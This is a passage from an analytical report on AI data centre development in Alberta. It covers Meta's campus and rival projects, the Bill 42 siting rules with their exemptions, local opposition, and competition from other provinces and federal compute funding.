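TransAlta's chief executive, Joel Hunter, told analysts in November that an October open house had drawn about 180 people and no protests. Residents mostly asked about noise and water. Hunter also praised the province for limiting how much power data centres can initially take from the grid, saying it was being "very deliberate" about protecting reliability and affordability. TransAlta holds one of only two contracts issued under that limit, so it benefits from the scarcity of grid access.

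Expanding from 230 MW to 1,600 MW would be much harder than building the first phase. The partners would have to request the other 1,370 MW under the rules that took effect in 2026, and match it with generation. They might be able to use some of TransAlta's existing capacity if the AESO declared it underutilized. Otherwise they would need a new plant one and a half times the size of Greenlight's first phase.

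### Genesee and Lynx

Two of the companies that will sell power to Meta are also pursuing larger projects. On 3 December 2026 the American private equity firm Apollo announced a C$14 billion takeover of Capital Power. *Capital Power deal means a lot more energy for Alberta data-centre development* (Potkins, 2026) reports that Avik Dey now sees room for up to 2 GW of data centres at the company's Genesee plant within four years. Capital Power had previously asked to connect 1.5 GW there. Dey said the company had talked to several hyperscalers but did not name them.

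The takeover is slightly larger than Meta's investment, but Apollo is buying an existing company, and the purchase price does not fund any construction in Alberta. Capital Power does gain an owner with access to a great deal of capital, which should help if a customer signs. Dey described Genesee's prospects on the day he announced the sale, when he had every reason to be optimistic.

Genesee has about 10,000 acres that Capital Power could develop and nearly 1.9 GW of generating capacity. The plant already supplies other Albertans, and Capital Power has promised Meta 250 MW from its Alberta fleet. A 2 GW data centre at Genesee would therefore need a lot of new generation to avoid taking power from existing customers.

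Pembina's next project may be even larger. *Another giant data centre is in the works for northern Alberta* (Potkins, 2026) reports that a newly formed company linked to Pembina and its partners bought 134 acres near Greenlight in October 2026. AESO filings describe a data centre in the same area, Lynx, that could draw up to 3.6 GW, and a gas plant, Sturgeon Gas, that could supply it. Pembina declined to explain its plans for the land.

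The 134 acres are less than 8% the size of Meta's site, so they could hold a power plant but hardly a campus three times as powerful as Meta's. Pembina would need more land, a customer and many more turbines. It has said it will not build plants without a committed buyer, so Lynx seems to be preparation for a deal.

Pembina is also in talks about expanding Greenlight. Burrows told analysts that the company saw data centre power as "a business, not a project". An expansion would support that description, but if Meta took the extra power, Alberta would still lack a second tenant.

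### Wonder Valley

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, announced the Wonder Valley data centre campus in December 2024, the same month Alberta published its data centre strategy. His company, O'Leary Digital, wants to build it about 40 km south of Grande Prairie, in the Municipal District of Greenview. The campus would generate its own power off the grid, mainly from gas. Most reports put its full size at 7.5 GW and its cost at C$70 billion, though *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gives 9 GW.

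The C$70 billion budget is low for a campus with seven and a half times the capacity of Meta's Alberta data centre, although Heer finds the figure not credible because it would pay for five of Meta's. At Greenlight's construction cost of about C$4.3 million per megawatt, 7.5 GW of gas plants would cost about C$32 billion. That would leave C$38 billion for the data centres, or about C$5 billion per gigawatt. Meta expects to spend C$13 billion on its first gigawatt, probably excluding chips. Either O'Leary Digital can build for far less than Meta, or C$70 billion would not pay for the whole plan.

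Getting the equipment would also be a problem. Each of Greenlight's units produces 466 MW, so Wonder Valley would need about 16 of them. It would also need spares to cover breakdowns, because an off-grid campus has no other source of power. Greenlight's owners reserved two turbines in October 2025 for a plant due to start up almost five years later.

Almost two years after the announcement, Wonder Valley had no publicly announced tenant, and Greenview's planning department told The Verge that it had received no permit applications. Heer describes the redesignation of the site's land as the most recent progress. O'Leary Digital has a land purchase agreement with the municipality, but some of its details are redacted. *'Release the O'Leary Files'* (MacPherson, 2026) reports that a resident was still seeking those details in September. Without them, the public can't tell how much the company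 has paid or whether it can withdraw.

The water supply is the most advanced part of the plan, and it is now before the courts. The province granted Greenview a licence to take six million cubic metres from the Smoky River to cool the data centre, according to *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court* (Appel, 2026). That would cover about a quarter of the 24 million the finished campus would need. If these are yearly amounts, as is usual for such licences, the full campus would use about 3.2 million cubic metres per gigawatt, some 40 times what the farm comparison implies for Meta's campus. Actual use may be lower than the licensed maximum, but that alone cannot explain so large a difference. O'Leary Digital probably plans to use a more water-intensive form of cooling, or to use some of the water for power generation.

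Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a First Nation of about 4,000 members, has asked the courts to review three provincial decisions:

- the water licence, which it says the province granted without first consulting it
- the exemption of Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment
- the province's choice of its lowest level of consultation, which gave the First Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans

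O'Leary Digital tried and failed to have the water case thrown out on the grounds that the First Nation had not included the company in it. Weisberg (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*, reported that a court would hear the case in December 2026. The other two challenges date from September and October.

A judicial review examines how a government made a decision, so a win for the First Nation would not necessarily stop the project. The court could order the province to consult properly or reconsider the exemption. Chief Sheldon Sunshine said going to court seemed to be the only way for his members to get answers. The timing is bad for O'Leary Digital even if the province wins, because a hyperscaler that wants to open by mid-2028 is unlikely to choose a site with three unresolved lawsuits.

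### Synapse in Olds

Synapse Real Estate Corp. got further with regulators than O'Leary Digital, but they rejected its proposal. It planned a 1 GW off-grid data centre in ten buildings at Olds, a mainly agricultural community north of Calgary, with 1.4 GW of gas-fired generation. The extra 400 MW would have let the campus keep running while some units were down for repairs. At Greenlight's construction cost per megawatt, that spare capacity would cost about C$1.7 billion to build. Meta gets similar protection from its grid connection.

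BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan* (2026) reported on 17 August 2026 that the commission had rejected the power plant. It found that the project was too close to the surrounding community and that Synapse had not justified its choice of location. The site was inside the town limits, near homes and businesses, and many residents opposed it. *When big data comes to a small town* (Krugel, 2026) described lawn signs appearing across the town in early July.

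The AUC ruled only on the power plant, because municipalities decide on zoning for the data centre itself. This makes little practical difference for an off-grid project, because the data centre would have no other power supply. The commission's reasons concern the site Synapse chose, so a similar plant in an industrial area might be approved.

Alberta gives data centres that bring their own power priority for grid connections, but the AUC still considers whether each plant is in the public interest. It approved Greenlight, in the Industrial Heartland, less than two months before it rejected Synapse. The two decisions suggest that a good site matters as much to a project as a source of gas.

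### Smaller projects and land purchases

Alberta already has a data centre industry, but on a much smaller scale than Meta's project. Much of it is colocation, in which a building's owner rents space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. *Alberta Data Centre Projects & Map*, published by the independent tracker Alberta Data Centre Watch, lists two operating centres owned by eStruxture, a 9 MW site in Calgary and a 26 MW site in neighbouring Rocky View County. The larger site opened in 2023, runs on grid power and uses a cooling system that needs no water. Meta's campus would have nearly 40 times its capacity.

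Colocation is an easier business to start because the owner can fill a building with many customers and doesn't need a hyperscaler. But this market existed before the province's strategy, so its success is weak evidence that Alberta can attract gigawatt campuses.

Data District, a division of the Swiss asset manager Alcral, announced four AI data centres in December 2025 with its partner Technologies New Energy. The partner would supply gas generators and batteries, and some additional power would come from the grid. Invest Alberta (2025) gave the centres' combined capacity as about 240 MW and the development budget as C$1.26 billion. That is C$5.3 million per megawatt, about 40% of what Meta plans to spend per megawatt, so the budget may exclude substantial costs.

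The sites would average 60 MW, below the 75 MW threshold in Alberta's grid rules, but the AESO could still count them as one large data centre because they share an owner. The Deep Dive's *Swiss-Backed Firm Announces $1.3B Data Center Development in Alberta* reported that construction and operations would both start in Olds in 2026, and that construction would move to Bonnyville in 2027. It is unclear whether the Olds site has met either target.

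Other developers have started by buying land. Beacon Data Centers is one of the most active. The New York firm Nadia Partners set it up to build AI data centres in Alberta. In October 2025 the provincial cabinet exempted Beacon and another American-owned company, Vibro Information Services, from limits on foreign land ownership. *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta* (Lennox, 2026), a critical feature in the magazine Alberta Views, reports that the two companies acquired more than 4,000 acres across five counties. Vibro, which has published almost nothing about itself, acquired about 1,840 of those acres.

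Lennox, who used to work in criminal intelligence for the national police, suspects the companies are connected because their land in Sturgeon County is adjacent. A simpler explanation is that developers often end up next to each other because they look for the same things, such as industrial zoning, gas and power lines. Pembina's associates also bought land near Meta's site.

By Lennox's count, foreign companies now control more than 10,000 acres of Alberta land for AI data centres, nearly six times the area of Meta's site. These purchases show that investors are willing to put some money into Alberta, but buying land is a much weaker commitment than ordering turbines or hiring builders, because land is a small part of a data centre's cost and can be resold if the project fails.

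### Seventy proposals

About 70 data centres were under consideration in Alberta when the government introduced Bill 42 in November 2026, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes*. Meta's is the only gigawatt-scale campus known to be under construction. Smaller centres may also be under construction, but the Government of Alberta's data centre website features only Meta's and gives no total.

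Other counts differ because they cover different things. Alberta Data Centre Watch has 71 records, including cryptocurrency mines and colocation centres that have operated for years. *Decoding Alberta's AI data centres* (Howey, 2026) reported in September that the province was working with about 25 developers on roughly 50 possible sites. The AESO's queue excludes projects planned without a grid connection, such as Wonder Valley.

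The number of developers, 25, is probably the best guide to how many serious sellers there are. They average two sites each, and many are offering the same few hyperscalers a choice of location, so a single deal could make several proposals redundant. Dzieza describes many such projects as "paper data centers", which developers announce at their maximum theoretical size in the hope of attracting a tenant. Their combined capacity is therefore a very poor measure of demand.

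Some proposals have already been withdrawn. In 2026, KALiNA Distributed Power dropped the data centre from its planned gas plant and data centre project in Leduc County but kept developing the plant, according to Baxtel. This is sensible for the company because a gas plant can sell electricity into Alberta's open market without a data centre next door.

Few proposals normally reach construction this early. Many of these projects are less than two years old, and the AESO has not yet given developers outside its first allocation a way to get a grid contract. Five months is also a short time for a second multibillion-dollar commitment, since Meta took about two years from its first meeting with Alberta officials to reach a deal. If no other hyperscaler has signed a year after the AESO begins offering new contracts, the shortage of customers will be harder to attribute to timing.

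### What developers say is holding them back

Developers, technology companies and officials met in Calgary in September 2026 for the Data Centre West conference. Lees and Kennedy, whose law firm lists the Greenlight deal among its client work, wrote that power was the main topic and concluded that grid access had become the binding constraint on data centres in Alberta. They also wrote that speculative interest had turned into billions of dollars of committed investment. Meta's campus and Greenlight account for nearly all of the large commitments.

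A second campus would need many of the same electricians, pipefitters and turbine suppliers as Meta's. If construction at Keephills or Genesee started in 2027, the project would be hiring in the Edmonton region while Meta had up to 3,000 workers on its site.

Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president of public policy at Amazon Web Services, said that Canadian copyright law essentially bars companies from training large AI models in the country, and that this greatly limits how much data centre capacity they can build there. Training involves copying huge amounts of text and other material, and the Copyright Act has no explicit exception for analysing data in this way. Lees and Kennedy think the uncertainty could leave Canadian data centres with mostly storage and inference (running trained models).

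"Essentially bars" is probably too strong. Without an explicit exception, companies are exposed to lawsuits, but it is unclear how a court would rule. Amazon would also benefit from a more permissive law, and Meta committed more than C$13 billion to Alberta under the current one. The uncertainty could still drive away some customers, because a company that wants to train and run its models at the same site has a reason to look elsewhere.

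## Local opposition and the siting law of December 2026

Data centre developers in Alberta can also face opposition from people who live near their sites. By August 2026, residents had helped stop two large proposals. In November the government introduced Bill 42, which it said would keep data centres away from homes and the best farmland. The legislature passed the bill on 1 December, but the government has not yet written most of the rules it promised.

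### Who objected and why

The AUC granted standing to 680 residents of Olds, a town of about 9,000, in its review of Synapse's gas plant. Standing gave them the right to take part as people the project could directly affect. The figure comes from press coverage listed in *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required*, an overview by the Environmental Law Centre, an Alberta legal charity. The overview also lists coverage of farmers in Rocky View County, next to Calgary, who fought off a proposal by Kineticor, the company that came up with Greenlight and succeeded with it in the Industrial Heartland.

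Further north, people packed a community hall in June 2026 to raise concerns about Wonder Valley, and Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation went to court. Across these disputes, the Environmental Law Centre found that opponents worried most about water, the loss of farmland, noise, the look of the buildings and the heat they would release. The opposition New Democratic Party has focused on power bills.

Opponents protested at the legislature in Edmonton on 27 June, two days after the AUC approved Greenlight and 11 days before Meta confirmed its plans. *Province says new data centre policies will address Albertans’ concern* (Ekelund, 2026) includes a photograph of a protester whose sign reads "No data centres, save our water".

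The slogan fits some projects much better than others. Meta plans to use very little water, but the Municipal District of Greenview holds a preliminary certificate to divert up to 24 million cubic metres a year for industry in the area where Wonder Valley would be built. The Environmental Law Centre objects to developers relying on a municipality's licence because this makes it harder to hold them accountable for the water they use.

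These events are good evidence of strong feeling near particular sites, but not of opinion across Alberta. People who would live beside a gas plant have far more at stake than most Albertans, and only a province-wide poll could show how many others share their view.

By autumn, concern had also reached the cities. On 17 November, Calgary's council voted to work on land-use rules for data centres and to look into a temporary pause on new applications. Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026) reports that the council did not impose a moratorium, and that it was unclear how either step would affect a major project already proposed for the northeast of the city. The province introduced Bill 42 the next day.

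The government presented the bill as a response to public input, with Glubish saying "Albertans told us what matters most" in the Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026). The news release does not state how the government consulted people, how many took part or what they asked for. But the promises in the release match most of the complaints about homes, farmland, water and noise, so the government's claim to have listened is plausible.

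The Environmental Law Centre wants Alberta to require environmental assessments and a specific environmental approval for data centres, but the province's published list of Bill 42 protections includes neither. Alberta law does not automatically require an assessment for a data centre or a gas-fired power plant. A provincial official decided that neither Wonder Valley nor the Olds project needed one, and a federal agency reached the same conclusion about two other Alberta data centres.

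### The promised rules

Under the government's plan, nobody could build a data centre of 10 MW or more within 600 metres of a home. The AUC would measure from the edge of the project site, which is stricter than measuring from the buildings. A square site of 1,750 acres, the size of Meta's, would need about 3,600 acres without a home, including the 600-metre strip around it.

The Government of Alberta describes two main exceptions. A homeowner could agree to a data centre closer to their house, if the AUC validated the agreement. A municipality could also ask the AUC for a different distance, but only for a data centre under 75 MW with no on-site power plant. Centres below 10 MW would stay under municipal zoning.

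The first exception makes the rule much easier to meet in the countryside than in a town. A company spending billions of dollars can pay a few farm families generously for their consent, or buy their houses, but it could hardly do the same with hundreds of homeowners in Olds, any one of whom could refuse. The second exception matters more in cities, where few sites are 600 metres from every home. A project the size of eStruxture's 26 MW centre near Calgary might need it.

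The farmland rule uses a soil rating that runs from Class 1, land with few limits on growing crops, to Class 7, where crops can't grow. Large data centres could not use Class 1 or 2 land. In 14 municipalities that have neither class, they could not use Class 3 land. The ban would also cover land that farmers currently irrigate.

The province says this would protect more than 14 million acres, about 9% of Alberta and more than a quarter of its farmland. Its separate figures for irrigated and top-class land add up to 15.5 million acres, probably because some land is in both categories. Even if developers built all 70 proposed data centres on prime farmland and made each as large as Meta's site, they would take up less than 1% of the protected area. The rule will do more for particular farming communities than for Alberta's food production. It could still affect developers, because much of the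 best soil lies between Edmonton and Calgary, close to workers and existing power lines.

Large data centres would also have to cut their use of cooling water to "close to zero" and report how much they use. Jorden Dye, director of the Business Renewables Centre-Canada, told Ekelund that the water limits were good news but that the bill fell short on other environmental concerns. A campus with dry cooling would easily meet the limits, but Wonder Valley might have to change its cooling design.

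The heat rule is likely to achieve less. Developers would have to design and run their data centres so that greenhouses, factories or homes could use the excess heat, but the published description does not require anyone to take it. A gigawatt campus releases about as much heat in a year as 260,000 Alberta houses get from their furnaces and water heaters, assuming 120 gigajoules per house. A site far from homes will have few customers for that much heat and would need pipes to reach them. Much of the heat would also come in summer, when buildings need little heating.

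Glubish said data centres would have to meet the same noise and light standards as power plants. The AUC's noise rule already covered any gas plant on a data centre's site, so the change would matter most for centres that run entirely on grid power, which have no turbines but whose cooling fans can be loud.

The bill also creates a Data Centre Designation for sites that arrange their own power. The government says this would protect ratepayers, because developers would have to pay for their own power infrastructure and could not pass the cost on. Calgary Dispatch reports that qualifying data centres would also get more options for securing electricity, which could ease Alberta's restrictions on companies that generate power for their own use. The designation would not protect ratepayers from a rise in the market price of power. NDP member Kyle Kasawski told the legislature on 2 December that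 families' bills could rise by up to C$460 a year, a claim Glubish called misinformation, according to Palliser Post's *NDP MLA challenges minister over data centre power costs* (2026).

### What the Act contains

Six days after the government introduced the bill, MacPherson reported in The Energy Mix that the text lacked almost all the specific protections provincial leaders had promised (*Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*, 2026). Calgary Dispatch described much the same gap after the bill passed. The table separates what the legislature approved from what the cabinet or the AUC still has to decide.

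| Subject | In the Act | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | The AUC, for data centres above a certain size | The size, which the government intends to set at 10 MW |
| Distance from homes | A framework for limits on siting | The 600 metres and its exceptions |
| Farmland | A framework for restrictions | The detailed restrictions |
| Water, heat, noise and light | A basis for provincial standards | The standards |
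| Power supply | The Data Centre Designation | Detailed conditions |
| Projects already under way | An exemption from some siting rules | How far along a project must be |
| Serious pollution | A maximum fine of C$6 million for corporations in any industry | Nothing further |

The government answers this criticism by saying that it always meant to use both the Act and regulations. Its announcement on 18 November attributed the restrictions to "amendments and supporting regulations", which implied that the bill might not contain every number. Canadian legislatures also commonly write laws this way. Regulations can hold technical detail, such as how to map irrigated land, and the cabinet can correct mistakes in them quickly.

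The same flexibility weakens the protections. A later cabinet could reduce the minimum distance from 600 metres to 300 without a vote in the legislature. The government could have avoided this by putting the minimum in the Act and leaving only the exceptions to regulation. Some legal analysts similarly argued in CTV News' *Alberta failed to provide meaningful safeguards for data centres* (2026) that the legislation could have provided meaningful safeguards.

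Bill 42 went from introduction to third reading in 13 days. Calgary Dispatch, citing the legislature's record of bills, reports that it passed third reading on 1 December "on division", meaning the vote was not unanimous. Royal assent, the formality that turns a bill into an Act, reportedly came on 3 December. That day, the Government of Alberta's *Fall sitting concludes and delivers for Albertans* (2026) listed "even stronger rules for data centre development" among the laws passed but did not mention royal assent.

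None of the data centre provisions takes effect until the cabinet proclaims them, and by early December it had not announced a date. The cabinet will probably wait until at least some of the regulations are ready. Until the provisions take effect, a developer can still propose a data centre 300 metres from a farmhouse, though the AUC's decision in Olds suggests that one with its own gas plant might not be approved.

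### Which projects are exempt

The government plans to exempt a project from the distance and farmland rules if it has any one of the following:

- an AUC decision, or an AUC review under way
- a signed grid contract with the AESO
- a municipal development permit

It would also treat any data centre that is operating or under construction when the rules take effect as already approved. In November, Calgary Dispatch reported that the province had described a narrower exemption, for projects that had their development permits and were well into construction. The regulations will have to specify which version applies.

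Meta's campus should qualify under either, since construction was well under way by September and Meta has a signed grid contract. The province also seems unlikely to write an exemption that leaves out its most important project.

The campus might comply with the 600-metre rule anyway, but the public figures aren't enough to tell. The nearest property is about 1.2 km from the site's address. If the site is square, it is about 2.7 km across, so its edge could be much closer to that property than its address is. Because of the exemption, Meta doesn't have to argue over where to measure from. It is less clear whether new buildings for an expansion to 1.8 GW would also be exempt, or whether Meta would have to make its excess heat available.

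Keephills would also qualify because it has a grid contract, even though its partners have not decided to build. Wonder Valley has a water licence, but that is not on the list, so the project would need to qualify some other way.

The exemption the government now describes, for projects already under AUC review, is hard to reconcile with Glubish's statement to Ekelund that the new policies would give communities like Olds confidence that "this can never happen in their backyard". Synapse's plant was under AUC review for months before the commission rejected it in August. If the rules had taken effect during that review, with this exemption, the 600-metre limit would not have applied to the plant. The AUC could still have rejected it, but residents would have had to go through the same long process.

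A broad exemption also gives developers a reason to file applications before the rules take effect. The government could prevent a rush by choosing an earlier cut-off date, such as the day it introduced the bill. That would be fair to developers, who have known about the plans since then.

### Less power for municipalities

Municipalities have used zoning and development permits to control where data centres are built. Their control was already limited for projects that included a power plant, because the AUC's approval of a plant overrides local bylaws. Bill 42 extends the province's authority to data centres themselves, including those that take all their power from the grid. MacPherson describes this as shifting approval authority from municipalities to the province.

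This could help some residents. A county council may welcome a data centre for its property tax while the nearest neighbours live with the noise, and a provincial minimum distance would protect those neighbours even if the council wanted the project. The AUC has also shown that it will reject a project for being too close to homes. But a council that opposed a data centre more than 600 metres from any home could have less power to stop it. Calgary's work on its own rules could lose much of its effect if the AUC takes over decisions on all but the smallest centres.

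Mayors quoted in the government's release were mostly supportive. Dan Daley of Olds said the measures "appear to strike a reasonable balance". Alanna Hnatiw said Sturgeon County was encouraged but would keep pressing for action on the combined effects of development on roads and emissions. Amanda McDonald, who chairs a caucus of rural municipalities with heavy industry, welcomed the plan and said the caucus's members looked forward to reviewing the bill. Because the government chose whom to quote, these comments do not show how municipalities in general feel about losing authority.

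Opposition agriculture critic Heather Sweet raised the opposite problem, that developers could build several smaller projects. The provincial siting rules would not apply to centres under 10 MW, though the AESO's plan for data centres on local power lines might cover some of them.

### Whether the law makes Alberta more attractive

Capital Power's chief executive, Avik Dey, said in the government's release that the law "builds the investment certainty that brings projects to life". His company hopes to host data centres at its Genesee power plant, and the government says the new rules will recognise existing generation sites, industrial zones and brownfields (former industrial land). Capital Power would gain if farmland near towns became harder to develop, as would TransAlta at Keephills and Pembina in the Industrial Heartland.

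His argument is still reasonable. Synapse spent months in a regulatory process before learning that its site was unsuitable. If a fixed distance had been in place, Synapse would have known before it applied. With a single provincial regulator, developers would also not have to learn different local rules in each county. The restrictions do little to hinder the kind of project Alberta most wants. Meta chose an industrial zone and dry cooling before the government introduced the bill, and the leading candidates to follow it are mostly next to power plants or heavy industry.

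The law is worse for developers who bought farmland early and hoped to attract a tenant later. Some of their land may be too fertile or too close to a house to qualify. Losing those sites would do little harm to Alberta's prospects, because the province has far more proposed sites than customers. Losing a good site with a supportive council and a ready tenant would do more harm. This could happen even if the site narrowly failed the rules, because a data centre of 75 MW or more could not ask for a shorter distance from houses.

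Bill 42 will probably make Alberta slightly more attractive to the largest technology companies once the regulations exist, but for now it has added uncertainty. If the AESO opens its first intake before the cabinet finishes the siting rules, developers would have to pay the application fee without being sure they could build on their land.

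## Competition from other provinces and federal policy

Developers who don't want to wait for Alberta's rules can take their projects to Saskatchewan, British Columbia, Quebec or Ontario. None of these provinces appears to have offered a data centre a grid connection close to the 970 MW that Meta has in Sturgeon County, and by late 2026 Alberta was no longer offering connections of that size either. The federal government was directing most of its computing funding to Canadian-owned capacity, which Meta's campus will not provide.

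### Saskatchewan

Alberta's strongest rival project is in neighbouring Saskatchewan. Bell, Canada's largest communications company, is building a 300 MW AI data centre near Regina for about C$1.7 billion (Hemmadi, *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre*, March 2026). SaskPower, the provincially owned utility, will supply it from a grid that runs mainly on gas and coal. Bell expected to open the first phase in the first half of 2027, at least a year before Meta's campus.

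Bell is acting as a landlord, providing the buildings, power and fibre connections while its tenants bring their own chips. Two American companies have leased the whole site. Cerebras, a Californian chip maker, has taken 160 MW, and CoreWeave, which rents out computers built around Nvidia's chips, has taken 140 MW. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, described his approach as "Build when we have a contract", which is similar to how Pembina approaches power plants.

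Bell's C$1.7 billion works out to C$5.7 million per megawatt, less than half of what Meta plans to spend per megawatt. The total cost of Bell's site is about C$12 billion, including the tenants' chips.

Bell gets no direct public funding, but companies owned by the Saskatchewan government are supplying some of the infrastructure. SaskPower is building transmission lines, SaskTel is providing fibre and SaskEnergy is developing a gas pipeline, according to the magazine Policy Options. Bell may repay the cost through what it pays for these services, so the arrangement is not necessarily a subsidy. However, the province would bear some of the risk that Bell's tenants leave early.

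On 27 August 2026 Saskatchewan announced that it would not repeat the arrangement. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for provincially owned companies, said the grid had been able to supply Bell but that later data centres must produce their own power at their own cost, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026). Saskatchewan was then considering more than 30 applications. Alberta's technology minister had told Potkins in July that Alberta was in talks with 60 data centre proponents.

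The new framework also favours Canadian companies. Harrison said the real question was where AI infrastructure would be built and "whose laws will govern it". News reports described Canadian ownership as a requirement, but the law firm Blakes notes that the framework refers to "preferred partners". It is unclear whether the province would turn away an American developer, how much of a company Canadians must own, or whether the rule covers tenants as well as landlords. Bell's first phase would fail a rule that covered tenants, but the radio station CKOM reported that this phase is exempt because it draws its power from SaskPower's grid.

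Less than three weeks later, Bell and the province announced an expansion to 1.2 GW. Prime Minister Mark Carney joined the announcement at an investment summit in Toronto (Prisciak, 2026, *Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size*). At full size, the project would be larger than Meta's first gigawatt, but the commitment is much weaker. *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* (Bell Canada, 2026) describes a non-binding memorandum for up to 900 MW more, which Bell would build in phases as it signed customers. Bell warns investors in the release that "there can be no assurance that the expansion will occur".

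Bell's total of more than C$50 billion includes the tenants' chips and the power plants, which Meta's C$13 billion leaves out. Counted the same way, with outside estimates for the chips, Meta's campus and Greenlight would cost around C$88 billion. The Saskatchewan project is therefore not four times as large an investment as Alberta's, despite the two headline figures.

Bell's partners would build gas plants to supply the extra power. Pembina Institute's *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity* (2026) notes that the expansion would need about one and a half times the output of Saskatchewan's largest power station, which produces 582 MW, and that companies are waiting more than four years for gas turbines. Unless Bell's partners have already reserved turbines, most of the 900 MW is unlikely to be running before Greenlight.

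### British Columbia

British Columbia makes data centres compete for power. BC Hydro, the provincially owned utility, opened its first competition at the end of January 2026, with 400 MW on offer over two years, according to *AI data centres will have to compete for B.C. power* (Hemmadi, 2026). The competition covers AI, data centre and hydrogen export projects of 10 MW or more, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*. Mines, sawmills and factories do not have to take part. Winners still have to go through BC Hydro's ordinary connection process.

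Price is only one of the criteria. CFJC Today's *B.C. says AI and data centre projects must compete for power* (2026) reports that energy minister Adrian Dix said the province would favour projects with long-term economic, environmental, community and "data sovereignty benefits". Canadian companies would generally have an advantage, according to CBC News' *AI, data centre companies will have to compete for electricity in B.C*.

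Applicants had until 9 March, less than six weeks after the competition opened. One asked for more time, arguing that a longer deadline would bring in better projects. BC Hydro (2026) refused and said it expected to hold another competition in early 2028. It was due to notify the winners in September 2026, so a losing developer would wait well over a year for another chance. Alberta's AESO plans a new intake about every nine months, but it has not yet opened the first.

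British Columbia's known projects are small next to Meta's. In 2025 Bell announced six data centres in the province with a combined 500 MW. Telus is building two in Vancouver, one of them 100 MW, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Meta to build $13B AI data centre in Alberta* (2026). Spreading the load over several sites suits a utility with limited capacity on any one line, but a company that wants to train a large model needs its chips close together.

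### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec has some of the cheapest and cleanest electricity in North America, nearly all of it from hydroelectric dams. Under a law passed in 2023, any new project that needs 5 MW or more from Hydro-Québec, the provincially owned utility, must have a minister's authorization. The minister considers how much power the utility can spare and what the project would do for Quebec's economy, so a data centre competes for power with metal smelters and battery factories, which usually employ more people per megawatt.

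An Ontario law passed in 2025 lets the provincial government set conditions that data centres must meet before they connect to the grid. The government said it wanted to prioritize data centres that create jobs and keep data in Canada. The Logic reported on 30 November 2026 that Ontario data centres would pay higher electricity rates under a new rule.

Ontario and Quebec already host AI computing. CoreWeave runs a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, mainly for the Toronto AI company Cohere, and Cerebras announced in 2025 that its chips would power one in Montreal. These sites must be fairly small, because all of Canada's AI data centres together had only about 300 MW available in 2026, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026). Neither province appears to have a committed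 AI campus as large as Bell's first phase.

### Why the gigawatt went to Alberta

| Province | Who decides on power | Power on offer | Source | Largest committed project | Preference for Canadian owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | AESO for the grid, AUC for power plants | 1,200 MW, all allocated; another 1,600 MW set aside for temporary power | Mostly new gas plants | Meta: 1 GW, more than C$13 billion | None |
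| Saskatchewan | The province and SaskPower | None from the grid after Bell's first 300 MW | Gas and coal for Bell's first phase, then developers' own plants | Bell: 300 MW, C$1.7 billion | Yes, but its strength is unclear |
| British Columbia | BC Hydro, under provincial rules | 400 MW over two years | Mostly hydro | Telus: 100 MW, cost not given | Yes, through the selection criteria |
| Quebec | A minister, for 5 MW or more | Case by case | Nearly all hydro | None known on Bell's scale | None in the 2023 law |
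| Ontario | The provincial government | Case by case | Nuclear, hydro and gas | None known on Bell's scale | Keeping data in Canada counts in a project's favour |

The provinces differ most obviously in how much power one company could get. Meta's 970 MW is nearly two and a half times what British Columbia offered to all data centres over two years. It would raise Saskatchewan's peak demand of roughly 4,000 MW by almost a quarter, compared with about 8% in Alberta.

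How each province chooses among customers matters too. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, because Quebec's winter peak is above 40,000 MW and a gigawatt would add less than 3% to it. The AESO checked that projects were ready to build but did not ask whether a data centre was the best use of the power. Meta would have had a harder time meeting the other provinces' criteria, because its campus will provide few permanent jobs for its size and a foreign company building for its own use has little to offer on data sovereignty.

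Saskatchewan is as cold as Alberta, sits on the same gas pipeline network and has a government that wants data centres, so climate and gas do little to explain why Alberta attracted a project more than three times the size of Bell's first phase. Alberta's advantages were a larger grid with room left over from its coal plants, and a market in which private companies could build a power plant for Meta without a public utility's consent. SaskPower has an exclusive right to supply electricity in Saskatchewan, and Blakes notes that the province has yet to explain how developers who must bring their own power will get around that right.

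This comparison is limited evidence about Meta's decision because Meta was close to a deal in Alberta by October 2025, before British Columbia opened its competition and ten months before Saskatchewan introduced its ownership rule. Simes reports in *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian and supply own power* that Harrison said his government had wanted Canadian companies to lead such projects "from the very, very beginning", so an American company might have been less welcome in Saskatchewan even in 2025. Meta's serious alternatives may all have been in the United States anyway.

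The table is a better guide to what the next large customer will find. Alberta and Saskatchewan now offer nearly the same terms, allowing a developer to have a data centre if it also builds a gas plant. Alberta's advantages include temporary grid power while the plant is under construction, clearer rights for private generators and no objection to American owners. But neither province still offers the feature that best explains Meta's choice, a large, firm grid connection that did not depend on a new plant.

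### Federal money for sovereign compute

Electricity is mainly a provincial matter, so the federal government has little say over who gets it. It influences where companies build through funding, environmental rules and its own purchases of computing. In 2024 it set out a C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy, which included up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public computing such as a research supercomputer, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing.

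The last of these, the AI Compute Access Fund, grew to C$1 billion in November 2026. It pays part of what Canadian companies spend on renting computing power to develop and run AI. When the fund began in 2025, it covered 67% of eligible costs whether the provider was Canadian-owned or the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. It now covers up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% if it is a subsidiary, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026).

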